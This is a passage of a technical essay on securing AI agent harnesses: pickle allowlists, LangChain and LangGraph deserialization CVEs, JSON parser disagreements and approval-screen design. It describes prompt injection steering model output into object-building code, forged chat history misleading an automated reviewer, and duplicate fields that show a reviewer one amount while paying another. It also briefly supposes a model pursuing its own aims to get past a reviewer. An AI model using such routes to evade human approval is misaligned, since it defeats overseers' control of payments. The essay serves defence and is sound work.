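PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, generates a separate allowlist for each library. The program that created a model is usually not available, but the library that defines the model's class is, so PickleBall analyzes the library's source code to work out what a benign model of that class could contain.

PickleBall starts with the model's class and works through a queue of classes until the queue is empty. If a class names a function that should rebuild its objects, PickleBall permits the function and adds the types of its arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and adds its subclasses and the types of its fields. For example, an invoice class with a due date would lead it to the date class but not to a function that runs operating-system commands, because no part of an invoice needs one.

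The result is two lists, one of things a pickle may import and a shorter one of things it may call. A replacement for Python's pickle module enforces both during loading. If a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and stops with an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. This allows for mistakes in the analysis, since many models carry leftover training information that isn't needed to run them.

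The PickleBall paper reports tests on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models. A benign model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same result as with ordinary pickle.

| Loader | Benign models loaded | Malicious models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch weights-only | 157 of 252 (62.3%) | 84 of 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 of 252 (79.8%) | 84 of 84 |

PickleBall's advantage came entirely from four libraries whose models PyTorch's weights-only loader couldn't open at all. Among these libraries, PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 models for Flair but only 15 of 51 for YOLOv11, an image-recognition library. Many of the YOLO failures happened simply because the model files and the policy used different names for the same class. On the other libraries, PickleBall did no better than the weights-only loader, and on one it did slightly worse.

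PickleBall's perfect score on malicious models is less impressive than it looks, because none of the 84 was designed to get past it. Existing scanners had found 82 of them, and the team built the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall's policies also permit calls to between 61 and 64 functions and classes per library, although the benign models used only between 2 and 11. An attacker might be able to combine permitted calls to do harm, as in a gadget chain. The team knew of no such attack but didn't rule one out.

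PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write a policy, which it does once per library version, and added less than 2% to the median loading time. Preparing the libraries took more effort, since the team had to edit the source code of five of the 16 before its tool could analyze them properly.

### Removing the format

The remaining repair is to stop reading the dangerous format, which leaves no list to maintain and no enforcement code to get wrong. Microsoft did this with BinaryFormatter, .NET's counterpart to Java serialization. In .NET 9, released in November 2024, a program that calls BinaryFormatter gets an error.

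Removing BinaryFormatter also breaks every program that depended on it. To soften this, Microsoft offers a separate, unsupported package that restores the old behavior and its risks, and a new reader that decodes existing BinaryFormatter files into plain records without creating the objects they describe. Programs on the older .NET Framework still have BinaryFormatter, so the removal protects only software that has moved to the newer platform.

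SafeTensors does the same for AI models. Reading a file takes very few operations, and independent security audits have supported the format's design. However, it can't store the other Python objects that some models include, and converting a model to the format can cause problems.

The release of SafeTensors, a safe alternative, has not displaced pickle. In March 2025, two and a half years after its release, 21% of the popular repositories that Kellas and colleagues counted still offered models only as pickles, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Downloads of pickle models were growing. Many developers who add a SafeTensors version also keep the pickle for older software. Large language models usually come in safer formats, but people who adapt and republish them sometimes add a pickle containing their training settings. A user who loads the whole folder is then exposed to that pickle,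 even though it contains none of the model's weights.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged companies in an August 2026 review to eliminate whole types of flaw, which also removes the ones nobody has found yet (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). The evidence on deserialization supports this general advice. Lists of forbidden classes have needed repeated additions, while allowlists and restricted loaders work well when somebody knows exactly what the data should contain. A new harness has no old files to support, so it can avoid code-capable formats from the start with almost no extra work.

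Changing the outer format isn't enough, however. One of the 2015 attacks on WebSphere arrived as XML, which many developers considered a safe replacement for Java streams. The XML contained a serialized Java object encoded as text, which WebSphere decoded and deserialized (InfoQ, 2015).

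## Plain JSON that agent frameworks turn back into objects

The WebSphere attack hid a serialized object inside XML. JSON can carry objects too, and agent frameworks often use it that way on purpose. An agent's state includes messages, prompts and model settings, which in Python are objects of particular classes, and JSON has no notation for a class. So a standard parser first reads the text into plain values, and the framework then replaces some of the resulting dictionaries with live objects. The first premise, that reading a proposal yields only data, can fail during that replacement even if the parser works correctly.

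### Reserved markers and escaping

Suppose the framework behind the invoice agent has to save a due date. JSON has no dates, so the framework's developers decide that a table with the key `$date` will stand for one:

```json
{
  "invoice": "4711",
  "due": {"$date": "2026-12-31"}
}
```

When the framework loads this file, it finds the reserved key `$date`, builds a date object and replaces the inner table with it. This works well unless somebody else uses the same key.

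Northgate Paper's accounting software, as it happens, attaches notes to its invoices, and one of the fields in those notes is also named `$date`. The agent copies the notes into its state as ordinary data:

```json
{
  "notes": {"$date": "as agreed by phone"}
}
```

When it loads the data, the framework tries to convert "as agreed by phone" to a date and fails. If the note had contained a real date, the framework would have turned Northgate's text into an object without any error. This is only a nuisance with dates, but if the marker can stand for any of several hundred classes, whoever wrote the notes can choose the class.

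The usual remedy is escaping, which means marking a piece of data so that the reader takes it literally. The framework can put any ordinary table that contains the reserved key inside a wrapper:

```json
{
  "notes": {"$plain": {"$date": "as agreed by phone"}}
}
```

The reader removes the wrapper and returns the contents unchanged. `$plain` is now a reserved key too, so the framework must also wrap ordinary tables that contain it.

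Escaping has to happen when the framework writes the file, while it can still distinguish a date object from Northgate's table. Once both are on disk in the same notation, the code that loads the file can't tell which was which. The data format edn avoids this problem by giving tags their own notation, which can't be confused with the keys of an ordinary table. JSON has no separate notation for tags, so a framework has to use a key that may also appear in ordinary data.

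A marker that can only produce dates is about as safe as edn with one handler. The format can cause code to run when the data can name the class to build. Apache Burr, another agent framework, has such a marker. According to its *Serialization & Deserialization*, one loading function reads a class name from a reserved key in the saved data and imports that class. If developers don't supply an allowlist, the function issues a security warning and continues.

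### LangChain's missing escape

In LangChain's core library, the function `dumps` writes the framework's objects as JSON, and `load` rebuilds them. A reserved key marks each dictionary in the JSON that represents an object, and the dictionary's other entries give the class name and the constructor's arguments.

In December 2025, LangChain disclosed that `dumps` did not escape ordinary dictionaries containing the reserved key. If outside data included that key, `load` treated the data as one of LangChain's own objects. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. LangChain's JavaScript version had the same flaw, according to GCVE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025).

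The missing escape went unnoticed for two and a half years in a library with about 98 million downloads a month. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found it, plausibly explains that people looking for deserialization flaws tend to study the function that loads data, while this fault was a few missing lines in the function that writes it.

The maintainers' full advisory, *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2026), is in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. It identifies two fields of a model's response as the most common attack route. `additional_kwargs` holds extra data that comes with a message, and `response_metadata` holds details about how the model produced it. Prompt injection can influence both, and LangChain wrote them out and read them back during ordinary work such as streaming results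 to a user. Hostile text in an invoice could therefore pass through the model and become an object in the program. An approval screen that shows only a tool's name and arguments would omit both fields.

A developer who followed the standard advice never to load files from untrusted sources could still have been exposed, because the program itself had written an outsider's data into a file and later loaded it.

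The flaw didn't let the data name arbitrary Python functions, because `load` already refused classes from outside a set of trusted packages. But some of the trusted classes open files or make network calls when Python constructs them. A marked table could also name a secret, such as a password stored in the program's environment variables, and by default `load` filled in its value. Cyata found a way to send such secrets to an attacker. Its researcher looked for a way to run arbitrary code through `load` alone and did not find one, although a restored prompt template could run code if the program used it later.

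LangChain's patch fixed both `dumps` and `load`. `dumps` now wraps ordinary tables that contain the reserved key, much as in the `$plain` example. By default, `load` now builds only classes on an allowlist, no longer reads secrets from the environment, and rejects templates written in Jinja2, a template language that can run Python code. According to the advisory, the new defaults break some applications, but most should work unchanged.

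In its documentation for `load`, LangChain now recommends stricter limits than the patch imposes. It describes saved objects as "executable configuration", rates the default allowlist unsafe for untrusted data, and recommends permitting only chat messages or a short list of classes chosen by the developer. As with other allowlists, the permitted classes still run their own code. For instance, a saved chat model includes the web address it sends requests to, and `load` restores whatever address it finds. LangChain calls this expected behavior. LangChain's JSON is therefore still code-capable after the patch, by the definition used for pickle and YAML, though with far fewer classes available.

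### A second LangChain advisory

On May 8, 2026, LangChain disclosed a related flaw, CVE-2026-44843. Some older features called `load` with the widest possible allowlist to read back the inputs and outputs of earlier runs, although this required far fewer types. The new default didn't help because these features overrode it. The same release closed another gap in the escaping, where a check meant to recognize LangChain's own markers for secrets could also let outside data through unwrapped.

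Fewer applications were exposed this time. According to OSV's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026), an application was exposed only if it accepted structured data such as JSON from outsiders, passed it on with its nested tables intact, and used one of the older features. Applications that first reduced a user's input to a plain string were probably safe, because a marker inside a string is only text.

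One realistic result was a forged conversation. `load` could build chat messages that appeared to come from the user, the model or the system, and LangChain could store them in the history that the model reads on its next turn. An automated reviewer that relied on this history to judge a payment would also read the forged messages.

LangChain responded by deprecating the three affected features and announcing that future versions will require developers to specify which classes `load` may build. According to the advisory, developers should not use `load` as a general parser for web requests, tool inputs or chat messages.

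### Why a pause for approval needs deserialization

LangGraph can wait days for an approval because a component called a checkpointer saves the agent's state after each step. The saved state, called a checkpoint, contains much more than the pending tool call. For invoice 4711, it could include the conversation, the text of the invoice and any notes that Northgate attached. When the reviewer answers, LangGraph deserializes the whole checkpoint, perhaps on a different machine.

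LangGraph has to read the checkpoint even when the reviewer refuses the action, because approving and refusing both resume the paused run in the approval pattern that LangChain documents.

The approval request may itself be an object. UiPath, an automation company, supplies classes that developers use inside a LangGraph pause, for example to create a task for a person. A feature request on LangChain's forum, *Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, reports that these objects are saved in the checkpoint and that users see a security warning about them every time a run resumes.

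Approval is only one reason to keep checkpoints. LangChain's *Persistence* also lists continuing a conversation, recovering from a failure and returning to an earlier state. *ACRFence* (2026) names Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Agent Development Kit among the products that let an operator rewind an agent to an earlier checkpoint.

Restoring a checkpoint, even safely, doesn't undo what the agent has already done in other systems. *ACRFence* describes an agent that transfers $500, crashes, and resumes from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. It sends the money again under a new reference number, and the bank accepts this as a separate payment. None of the 12 frameworks in the paper's survey guaranteed that a tool call would run exactly once.

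### Flaws in LangGraph's saved state

Between November 2025 and June 2026, LangGraph's maintainers disclosed four flaws in how it deserializes saved data. The flaws differ mainly in how much access an attacker needed to exploit them.

| Flaw | Disclosed | What an attacker needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | November 2025 | A way to get data into the agent's saved state | Allowlist, and no more saving in the old JSON mode |
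| CVE-2026-27794 | February 2026 | Write access to an optional cache | Pickle turned off by default |
| CVE-2026-28277 | March 2026 | Write access to stored checkpoints | Optional strict mode with an allowlist |
| CVE-2026-48775 | June 2026 | Write access to stored checkpoints | Tighter limits on building objects from JSON |

The first was the most serious, because the attacker didn't need access to the database. LangGraph normally saves checkpoints in MessagePack, a compact binary format similar to JSON, but it could fall back on an older JSON mode, which would probably have sounded safer to a developer. In that mode a reserved marker could name any Python function, and LangGraph called the function when it read the checkpoint. According to OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (RCE stands for remote code execution), the flaw affected applications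 that let untrusted data into their checkpoints. An agent that copied structured notes from an invoice into its state could have been affected.

Version 3.0 of the checkpoint library fixed the flaw. It builds an object from JSON only if the developer has approved that exact class, and it no longer saves new checkpoints in the JSON mode.

The March 2026 flaw was in the MessagePack mode, which could also rebuild Python objects named in a checkpoint. To exploit it, an attacker had to alter the stored bytes, for example after breaking into the database. The maintainers point out in their advisory, which Miggo reproduces in full, that such access usually means a serious incident has already happened. The flaw would make that incident worse by letting the attacker also run code inside the agent's process, where there may be cloud credentials. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) gives it a moderate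 severity of 6.8.

The maintainers' assessment seems fair for an ordinary web service with a well-guarded database. It is less reassuring when the checkpoints are in a local file and the agent's tools can write files on the same machine, because the agent may then have the access that the advisory describes as a sign of a break-in. The checkpoint store should be somewhere the agent's tools can't reach. Anyone who can write to it could also change the payee in a pending payment, and preventing that is a matter of tying the approval to the action.

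The other two flaws follow the same pattern. OSV's *LangGraph* (2026) describes a cache for the results of finished steps, which fell back on pickle when MessagePack couldn't handle a value. The cache was off by default. In June the maintainers further restricted how JSON checkpoints are read. As a result, some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as plain tables instead of the objects the program saved, according to OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026).

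### LangGraph's strict mode

The fix for the March flaw protects only developers who turn it on. By default, LangGraph still rebuilds unregistered types and only logs a warning, as LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules* explains. In strict mode, it rebuilds only a built-in set of simple types (such as dates, decimal numbers and file paths), some of its own types, and any classes the developer has listed by name.

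In strict mode, LangGraph can also generate much of the list of permitted classes from the schema in which a developer declares what the agent's state may contain. The Java applications that Sayar and colleagues studied declared their types too loosely for this to work.

The protection has gaps. Some storage components don't accept the generated list, and LangGraph may then log a warning and skip the check. A developer's custom function for unpacking data can also bypass the list.

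The permissive default was still in place more than eight months after the advisory. The page for LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), released on November 14, states that the library "allows any Python type found in checkpoint data" and recommends strict mode for new applications. According to the logged warning, LangGraph will block unregistered types "in a future version".

Compatibility is the likely reason for the delay. According to the UiPath request, a company can't register a few of its own classes without switching the whole application to strict mode. In that mode, every unlisted object comes back as a plain table, so a program that expects an object may fail. The settings have also confused people. In the forum thread *How to register type in langgraph*, a user named sog reported trying to register a class through an environment variable and seeing no change. Another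 user read the source code and replied that no such variable exists.

A new invoice agent should be able to use strict mode with little difficulty. Its developers can go further and store the pending tool call as a single string of JSON. The framework then saves and restores only text, and the harness can read the string with a standard parser and check the result against the tool's schema.

### Upsonic and Pydantic AI

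Two other agent frameworks had flaws in 2026 that need a different kind of repair. One was Upsonic, whose server had an address where users could add tools. It accepted the tools in the format of cloudpickle, a library that extends pickle to carry the code of functions as well as their names. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-0773* (2026), the server did not require a login, so a stranger could run code with the server's privileges. Escaping would not help, because the feature exists to receive code. The server has to check who is sending the code and whether to trust them.

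The Pydantic AI flaw, CVE-2026-65975, came from an ordering mistake in a filter, not from unsafe object building. In some applications made with this framework, the user's browser sends the conversation history back to the server with each new message, so someone could add a tool call that the model never issued. Pydantic AI had a filter to remove such calls, but it selected which position in the list to inspect before another step cleaned up the messages. If the cleanup shortened the list, the filter inspected the wrong position and the forged call went through.

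According to *CVE-2026-65975 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, a forged call skipped the model's turn, so it also skipped any check that a developer had attached to that turn. Tools that the developer had marked as requiring approval still did not run automatically, so a forged `pay_invoice` call would have had to wait for approval if that tool had been marked. An approval requirement is therefore safer on the tool itself, where it applies however the call arrived. Versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0 fixed the flaw.

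### Whether anyone has exploited these flaws

LangGraph's maintainers reported no known exploitation of the March and June flaws and said they knew of no practical way to attack existing deployments. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) also lists no exploitation of the March flaw, but it dates from March 6, a day after GitLab's notice appeared. According to the same record, no patch is public, while GitLab lists version 1.0.10 as the fix, so a team that checked only one of these databases could respond wrongly.

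Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on September 1 that attackers were using a flaw in Langflow, an agent framework, to run Python code on other people's servers without logging in. The attackers were outsiders, and the report gives no sign that an agent took part.

None of the advisories describes an agent that used a flaw on its own initiative to get past a reviewer. Such a case would be unlikely to appear in them, since maintainers write advisories to tell developers which versions to replace, and the underlying reports mostly come from researchers who study code. LangChain's first advisory comes closest, showing that an outsider could use prompt injection to make a model write text that reaches the function that builds objects. A model pursuing its own aims could in principle write to the same fields, and the same escaping and allowlist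 would apply to what it wrote.

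## When two programs read the same text differently

Escaping and allowlists keep a tool call from running code while a program reads it. The call can still go wrong if the display code and the payment service get different data from the same text. Suppose the agent writes the amount of invoice 4711 twice:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "invoice": "4711",
    "supplier": "Northgate Paper",
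    "amount": 250.00,
    "amount": 2500.00
  }
}
```

If a payment request contains two amounts, and the display code keeps the first while the payment service keeps the last, the reviewer could approve 250.00 and the company pay 2,500.00. This kind of parser disagreement can happen even if neither parser is faulty. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, traces such disagreements to the interaction of components that "may individually appear bug-free". A model could repeat a field by accident, or hostile text in an invoice could prompt it to.

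Checking the call against the tool's schema usually doesn't help. In Bishop Fox's *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities* (2021), the security researcher Jake Miller explains that schema validators work on the object a parser has already produced. By then the parser has usually discarded one of the two amounts, and the other is a valid number.

### What the JSON standard leaves open

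Bray (2017) writes in RFC 8259, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the current JSON standard, that the names in an object "SHOULD be unique". In such standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. Bray calls the behavior of software that receives repeated names "unpredictable". Many parsers report only the last value, some report an error, and some return all the values.

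It isn't clear whether a parser may reject the call. Under the standard, a parser MUST accept every text that fits the JSON grammar, and a call with two amounts fits it. Ali and Smith read this requirement literally and see it as part of the problem, but Miller considers returning an error as acceptable as returning either amount.

Numbers can cause the same trouble. The standard lets each parser limit the size and precision of the numbers it accepts. Most software can store numbers in a 64-bit format called double precision, and programs that use it agree exactly on whole numbers up to 2^53 − 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,991. Above that, the format can't represent every whole number, so a parser has to round some of them. *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 12345678901234567, which one parser may keep, another may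 round, and a third may cut down to 32 bits. If this were a payment reference, a display written in JavaScript would show it ending in 68, while a payment tool written in Python would use the original number. An amount can be affected too, if the currency is counted in very small units.

The gaps in the standard are partly historical. Bray (2013), in *JSON Lesson*, found three definitions of JSON in use. The original website didn't mention repeated names, an earlier version of the standard advised against them, and the JavaScript standard required parsers to keep the last value. Programmers had already written parsers for each definition.

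### How often JSON parsers disagree

In a 2021 survey, Miller tested 49 parsers in 12 programming languages with inputs he expected to cause trouble, such as repeated names, invalid characters, comments and enormous numbers. When a name was repeated, seven parsers kept the first value instead of the last. Every language group had at least one parser with potentially risky behavior. Standard-library parsers followed the standard most closely, but developers often replace them with faster ones.

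The versions Miller tested are more than five years old, so his results are a poor guide to any particular parser today, but his explanation for why the problem persists is less dated. Apart from two crashes, the behaviors he found are harmless within a single parser, so they don't count as vulnerabilities in any one library, and maintainers may never change them. He also briefly tested some binary formats, including MessagePack, and found many of the same problems. LangGraph normally saves an agent's state in MessagePack.

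Möller and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, automated the search with differential testing, which gives several programs the same input and looks for different results. They tested 22 popular parsers in five languages. Their tool generated inputs by repeatedly altering a starting set of 566 JSON files, favoring inputs that made the parsers run new combinations of code. Each parser read an input and wrote it back out as JSON, and the tool compared the outputs.

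JSON can represent the same data in several valid ways, so the tool first had to convert the outputs to a common form. That required a parser, but the team had none it knew to be correct, so it used three and went by majority vote.

In 24 hours the tool found 29,266 valid JSON inputs that the parsers handled differently. The team sorted the differences into eight classes and compared all 231 pairs of parsers, of which only 29 showed no difference. Parsers in the same programming language were no more compatible than parsers in different ones, so a harness written entirely in one language can still have this problem if it uses two parsing libraries.

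The test compares what each parser writes back, so some of these differences come from errors in writing the data rather than reading it. The test's common form also appears to hide repeated names, so even the 29 compatible pairs may disagree about a call with two "amount" fields.

*Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, a 2026 poster by Kivalo and Ginzboorg from Aalto University in Finland, gives the most recent figures. They tested 41 parsers from ten languages and two database engines, starting with cases they picked by hand from the standard's known weak points and existing test collections. They found exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of the pairs they tested. The two studies' percentages can't be compared directly, because the poster doesn't define "exploitable" and its inputs included malformed JSON, which the Berlin team left out.

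Kivalo and Ginzboorg also audited about 20 open-source projects that use these parsers. They found three ways to bypass checks on incoming data and five flaws that could make a program hang or crash. In each bypass, one program checked a request, another acted on it, and the two read the JSON differently. Similarly, a reviewer checks a payment on an approval screen, and a separate payment service acts on it.

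Such disagreements have caused serious flaws before. Both research teams cite CVE-2017-12635, a flaw in the CouchDB database, which used one JSON parser to check who could become an administrator and another to grant that access.

The percentages apply to pairs of parsers and don't measure how often ordinary tool calls go wrong. All three projects searched for unusual inputs, whereas almost any two parsers will agree on a plain invoice. The risk is therefore probably small for honest mistakes but larger for hostile text.

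### PickleFuzzer and disagreements within one project

Pickle helps test whether JSON parsers disagree because they come from many unrelated teams, since the same organization maintains all three of pickle's main implementations. Python comes with a loader written in Python, a faster one written in C, and a disassembler. Scanners for malicious AI models use the disassembler, while the programs that open the models use a loader.

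Applegate and Kellas built PickleFuzzer to compare the three implementations. Pickle has no official specification, so they read the source code of all three and wrote a grammar for valid pickles. The tool uses the grammar to generate random pickles, normally with up to 20 instructions and a final STOP. It runs each pickle through all three implementations and checks whether some report an error while others don't. For the two loaders, it also compares what is left in the machine's memory at the end. To keep the test safe and repeatable, the tool replaces anything a pickle tries to import with a harmless stand-in.

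A week-long run produced over 42 million pickles that caused an error in some implementations but not others. Removing duplicates left 13 distinct discrepancies, and a 12-hour run with larger inputs added one more. The tool found each of the 14 within the first ten minutes of a run. Four were critical because they could let a malicious file get past scanners that rely on the disassembler.

The researchers also had someone with experience auditing Python code look for discrepancies by hand for about 60 hours. That person found 14 as well, but only ten of them matched the tool's. The tool and the auditor each missed four that the other found, so there may well be others that both missed.

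The researchers reported all their findings to the Python Software Foundation. When the paper appeared in May 2026, Python's maintainers had fixed six of the 14 discrepancies the tool found, including three of the four critical ones. They had left five open and decided against fixing the other three. Without a specification, it was often unclear which implementation was wrong, and the maintainers felt that some of the extra checks weren't worth adding. They also have a large backlog of other reports.

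In 13 of the 14 discrepancies, one implementation reported an error and another carried on. A reviewing program's response to an error therefore matters. In one of the researchers' tests, a scanner failed to read a malicious file, yet its summary listed no dangerous contents. A harness should refuse any action that its display code or automated reviewer can't read.

### Language-theoretic security

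Some researchers regard parser disagreements as a design problem and use a theory of grammars to study them, an approach called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) require programs that exchange messages to be able to reject bad input safely and to interpret each message identically.

A grammar is a set of rules that describes exactly which strings of characters are valid. LangSec's slogan "Full Recognition Before Processing!" means that a program should use none of its input until all of it has passed a check against a grammar. The opposite is a shotgun parser, in which checks are scattered among the code that processes the input. For example, a payment tool that looks up the supplier, then checks the amount, then looks for a due date may have already used the supplier's name when it finds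 that the amount is invalid.

The grammar should also be simple, partly because one can then prove that two parsers accept the same input. The relevant results concern context-free grammars, which can describe nesting. For example, a list can be an opening bracket, some values and a closing bracket, where any value can be another list. To recognize such a language, a program needs a stack to track the brackets it has yet to close. This kind of machine is called a pushdown automaton.

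No algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they describe the same set of strings. The usual proof starts by writing a complete run of a computer program as one long string. A context-free grammar can describe exactly the strings that are not correct records of a finished run, because a machine with a stack can guess where a mistake is and check it. If the program never finishes, no correct record exists, so the grammar describes all strings. An algorithm that could tell whether this grammar is equivalent to one for all strings could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

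An algorithm can, however, decide whether two deterministic pushdown automata, in which the next character and the stack determine every move, accept the same strings. Ali and Smith note that this was apparently not established until 1997. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011) advises designers to avoid more complex grammars wherever security depends on two parsers being equivalent.

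Accepting the same strings is only a weak form of agreement. Two grammars could both accept an invoice but group its parts differently. Ali and Smith argue that security depends on strong equivalence, which also requires the same parse tree, meaning the same division of the text into nested parts. An algorithm can decide whether any two context-free grammars are strongly equivalent. It adds a pair of brackets to each rule to show how the grammar divided each string. The bracketed grammars are deterministic, so the algorithm for deterministic grammars can compare them.

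### What the theory implies for JSON

The undecidability result does not apply to JSON, because JSON's grammar is deterministic. An opening brace can only begin an object, and a quotation mark can only begin a string, so a parser always has only one possible next step. An algorithm could therefore determine whether two JSON grammars match.

Nobody has a general method for proving that two real JSON parsers behave the same. They are ordinary programs, often with no explicit grammar, and the JSON standard lets them accept extensions such as comments. Ali and Smith found one parser that searched its input with a general text-search command. The Berlin and Aalto teams therefore tested parsers. Testing can find disagreements but can't rule them out.

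Two programs could read different amounts for invoice 4711 even if their parsers were proven to build the same tree. Both trees could contain both amounts, in the same order, and the programs could still choose different ones when they turned the trees into objects. Similarly, one program could round a large number that the other keeps exact. These are differences in meaning, which Ali and Smith recommend extending the grammars to cover.

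A ban on repeated names doesn't fit easily into JSON's grammar, because names can be any length and a machine with one stack can't compare each name with all the earlier ones. But a programmer can enforce the ban with a few lines of code that keep a list of the names seen so far. The ban is even easier to enforce for a single tool. `pay_invoice` has three known fields, so its grammar can require exactly those three, once each, in a fixed order.

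This suits agents well, since a harness has the field definitions for every tool it offers. At a 2025 LangSec workshop, von Hippel and Miyazono argued that securing the tool use and structured outputs of AI systems is inherently a LangSec problem.

### Rejecting ambiguous JSON

The most direct repair is to refuse text that two parsers might read differently. *The I-JSON Message Format* (RFC 7493; Bray, 2015) defines a stricter form of JSON for this purpose. Every I-JSON message is also ordinary JSON, so existing parsers can read it. I-JSON forbids certain invalid characters and repeated names within an object, even when escaped characters make the names look different. A protocol can require receivers to reject any message that breaks these rules.

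I-JSON is less strict about numbers. It only recommends against numbers that exceed double precision, so a valid message can still contain one. It recommends using strings for large numbers that must be exact. The invoice agent could also write its amounts as strings, such as `"250.00"`. Every parser would then return the same six characters, but the payment tool would have to interpret them as an amount of money.

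The harness has to check for repeated names while it parses the text, because afterwards one of the amounts may be gone. Many parsers don't do this by default. *I-JSON* (Bray, 2015) defines a kind of message, not a kind of parser, so a developer can't look for a parser that conforms to it. Miller advises parser maintainers to have their parsers report an error for repeated names and for any number they can't represent faithfully.

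I-JSON doesn't prevent every difference between parsers. Some parsers in the Berlin study changed or dropped ordinary data that I-JSON allows. Strict input leaves fewer cases in which two parsers can differ, but a harness that uses two parsers still depends on both being correct.

### Using one parser or parsing once

If the display code and the payment service use the same version of a parser with the same settings, a strange reading appears in both places, and the reviewer has a chance to notice it. But a company can't choose the parser inside somebody else's payment service. Even a shared parser may be inconsistent. Miller found one that, when a field appeared twice, returned the first value if a program read the field but wrote the second when it turned the object back into text.

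Parsing the model's text only once is better. The harness parses it with a strict parser, builds the display from the resulting object, and passes that same object to `pay_invoice`, so there is no second parse that could produce a different amount.

This is easy while everything happens in the memory of one program. But invoice 4711 may wait over a weekend for approval, or go to a payment service on another computer. Either way, the harness must turn the object back into text. It should generate that text from the object it displayed, rather than store or forward the model's original text. Miller notes that developers tend to forward the original because rewriting it seems like wasted work.

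Rewriting the text works when a strict parser has already refused any call with repeated names. Without that check it can fail, since two of the libraries in Miller's survey wrote repeated names back out. The harness can also write the new text in canonical form, so that equal data always gives equal bytes, which helps tie an approval to one exact action.

### The objection that strictness breaks things

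People have long known about repeated names, but the JSON standard only recommends against them because a ban would break existing software. Douglas Crockford, who created JSON, wrote in *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013), "In a perfect world, we would change the SHOULD to MUST, but we can't." Miller met developers who repeat names on purpose, using the first value as a comment on the second.

This is a good reason not to change a parser that must read any JSON file ever written, but a much weaker one for an agent harness. The text comes from a model that can try again, so the harness can return an error and request a corrected call, which adds a few seconds. The systems that receive the harness's calls don't need to change, because they already accept ordinary JSON without repeated names. Bray (2017), in *RFC 8259 STD 90*, recommends basing new protocols on I-JSON rather than on his own later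 standard.

Strictness can cause disagreements if only some of the programs apply it. Ali and Smith warn that a parser with extra rules can reject a message that another parser accepts. If the display code rejects a call with two amounts and leaves the screen blank, but the payment service can still run the call, the strict parser has made things worse. The display code's rejection also has to stop the payment service from running the call.

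I-JSON's standard recommends that programs ignore any field they don't recognize, so that developers can add new fields without breaking old software. That flexibility can hide part of an action from the reviewer. Suppose the payment service adds an optional `currency` field and nobody updates the display code. Both programs parse the call correctly, but the reviewer sees 250.00 and assumes it is in the usual currency. According to the standard, some protocols have needed the opposite rule, under which a program must understand every field, but that rule is generally too restrictive and brittle. With the stricter rule, an outdated display would refuse the call until somebody updated it. That seems worth the inconvenience for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

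## What the reviewer is shown

A strict parser can give every part of the harness the same invoice number, supplier and amount, but the sentence on the reviewer's screen may still omit a field or describe it badly. In some products, the agent writes that sentence. Designers of digital signatures have worked on the same problem since the early 2000s.

### What you see is what you sign

A computer signs a document digitally by combining the document's bytes with a secret key to produce a number, the signature. If anyone changes a byte, the signature no longer matches, so the signature commits the signer to those exact bytes. But the signer only read words on a screen. "What you see is what you sign" is the requirement that the words and the bytes agree.

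Kubbilun, Gajek and colleagues (2005), in *Trustworthy Verification and Visualisation of Multiple XML-Signatures*, require a document's display to be unambiguous, which rules out white text on a white background. They also require that, in a legal dispute, an expert be able to trace how the display was produced from the document, and that the computer showing it be free of tampering.

In one example, a technician signs part of an invoice to confirm the delivery, a salesperson signs the prices and the customer's details, and the invoice department signs the whole document. When a reader clicks on a signer's name, the parts that person signed turn dark and the rest fades. An approval screen for an agent should similarly show what the reviewer is approving, because the agent's explanation may appear beside the action, and the approval should cover only the action.

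Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the slogan is "intrinsically wrong". A signer never sees the signed bits, only one of their possible representations, and someone who checks the signature later may see another. They propose a different requirement:

```
F_signer(doc) ≡ F_verifier(doc)
```

Here `doc` is the signed bits, each F is everything a computer does to turn those bits into a display, and ≡ means the two displays have the same meaning. This equivalence has to hold for everyone who checks the signature, at any later time and on any computer. The displays don't have to look alike. A blurry faxed order is still valid if the recipient can confirm that it is complete and has only one meaning.

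With an agent, a program takes the place of the second reader. `pay_invoice` receives values rather than a display, so the sentence shown to the reviewer has to mean the same as what the function does with those values. "Pay 250.00 to Northgate Paper" and "Northgate Paper: 250" could both pass, but a sentence that leaves out the supplier could not. Lioy and colleagues offered a direction for research, not a finished method, and comparing meanings is much harder for a computer than comparing bytes.

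### Static formats and secure viewers

A signed document can look different from one day to the next even though its bytes stay the same. Alsaid and Mitchell write in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures* that it may contain a macro or script that changes the display, or that another computer may substitute a different font. They also review the remedies earlier researchers proposed, each of which has a drawback.

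| Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Turn off macros and scripts | Some documents become useless |
| Sign only static formats, such as plain text | Very few formats qualify |
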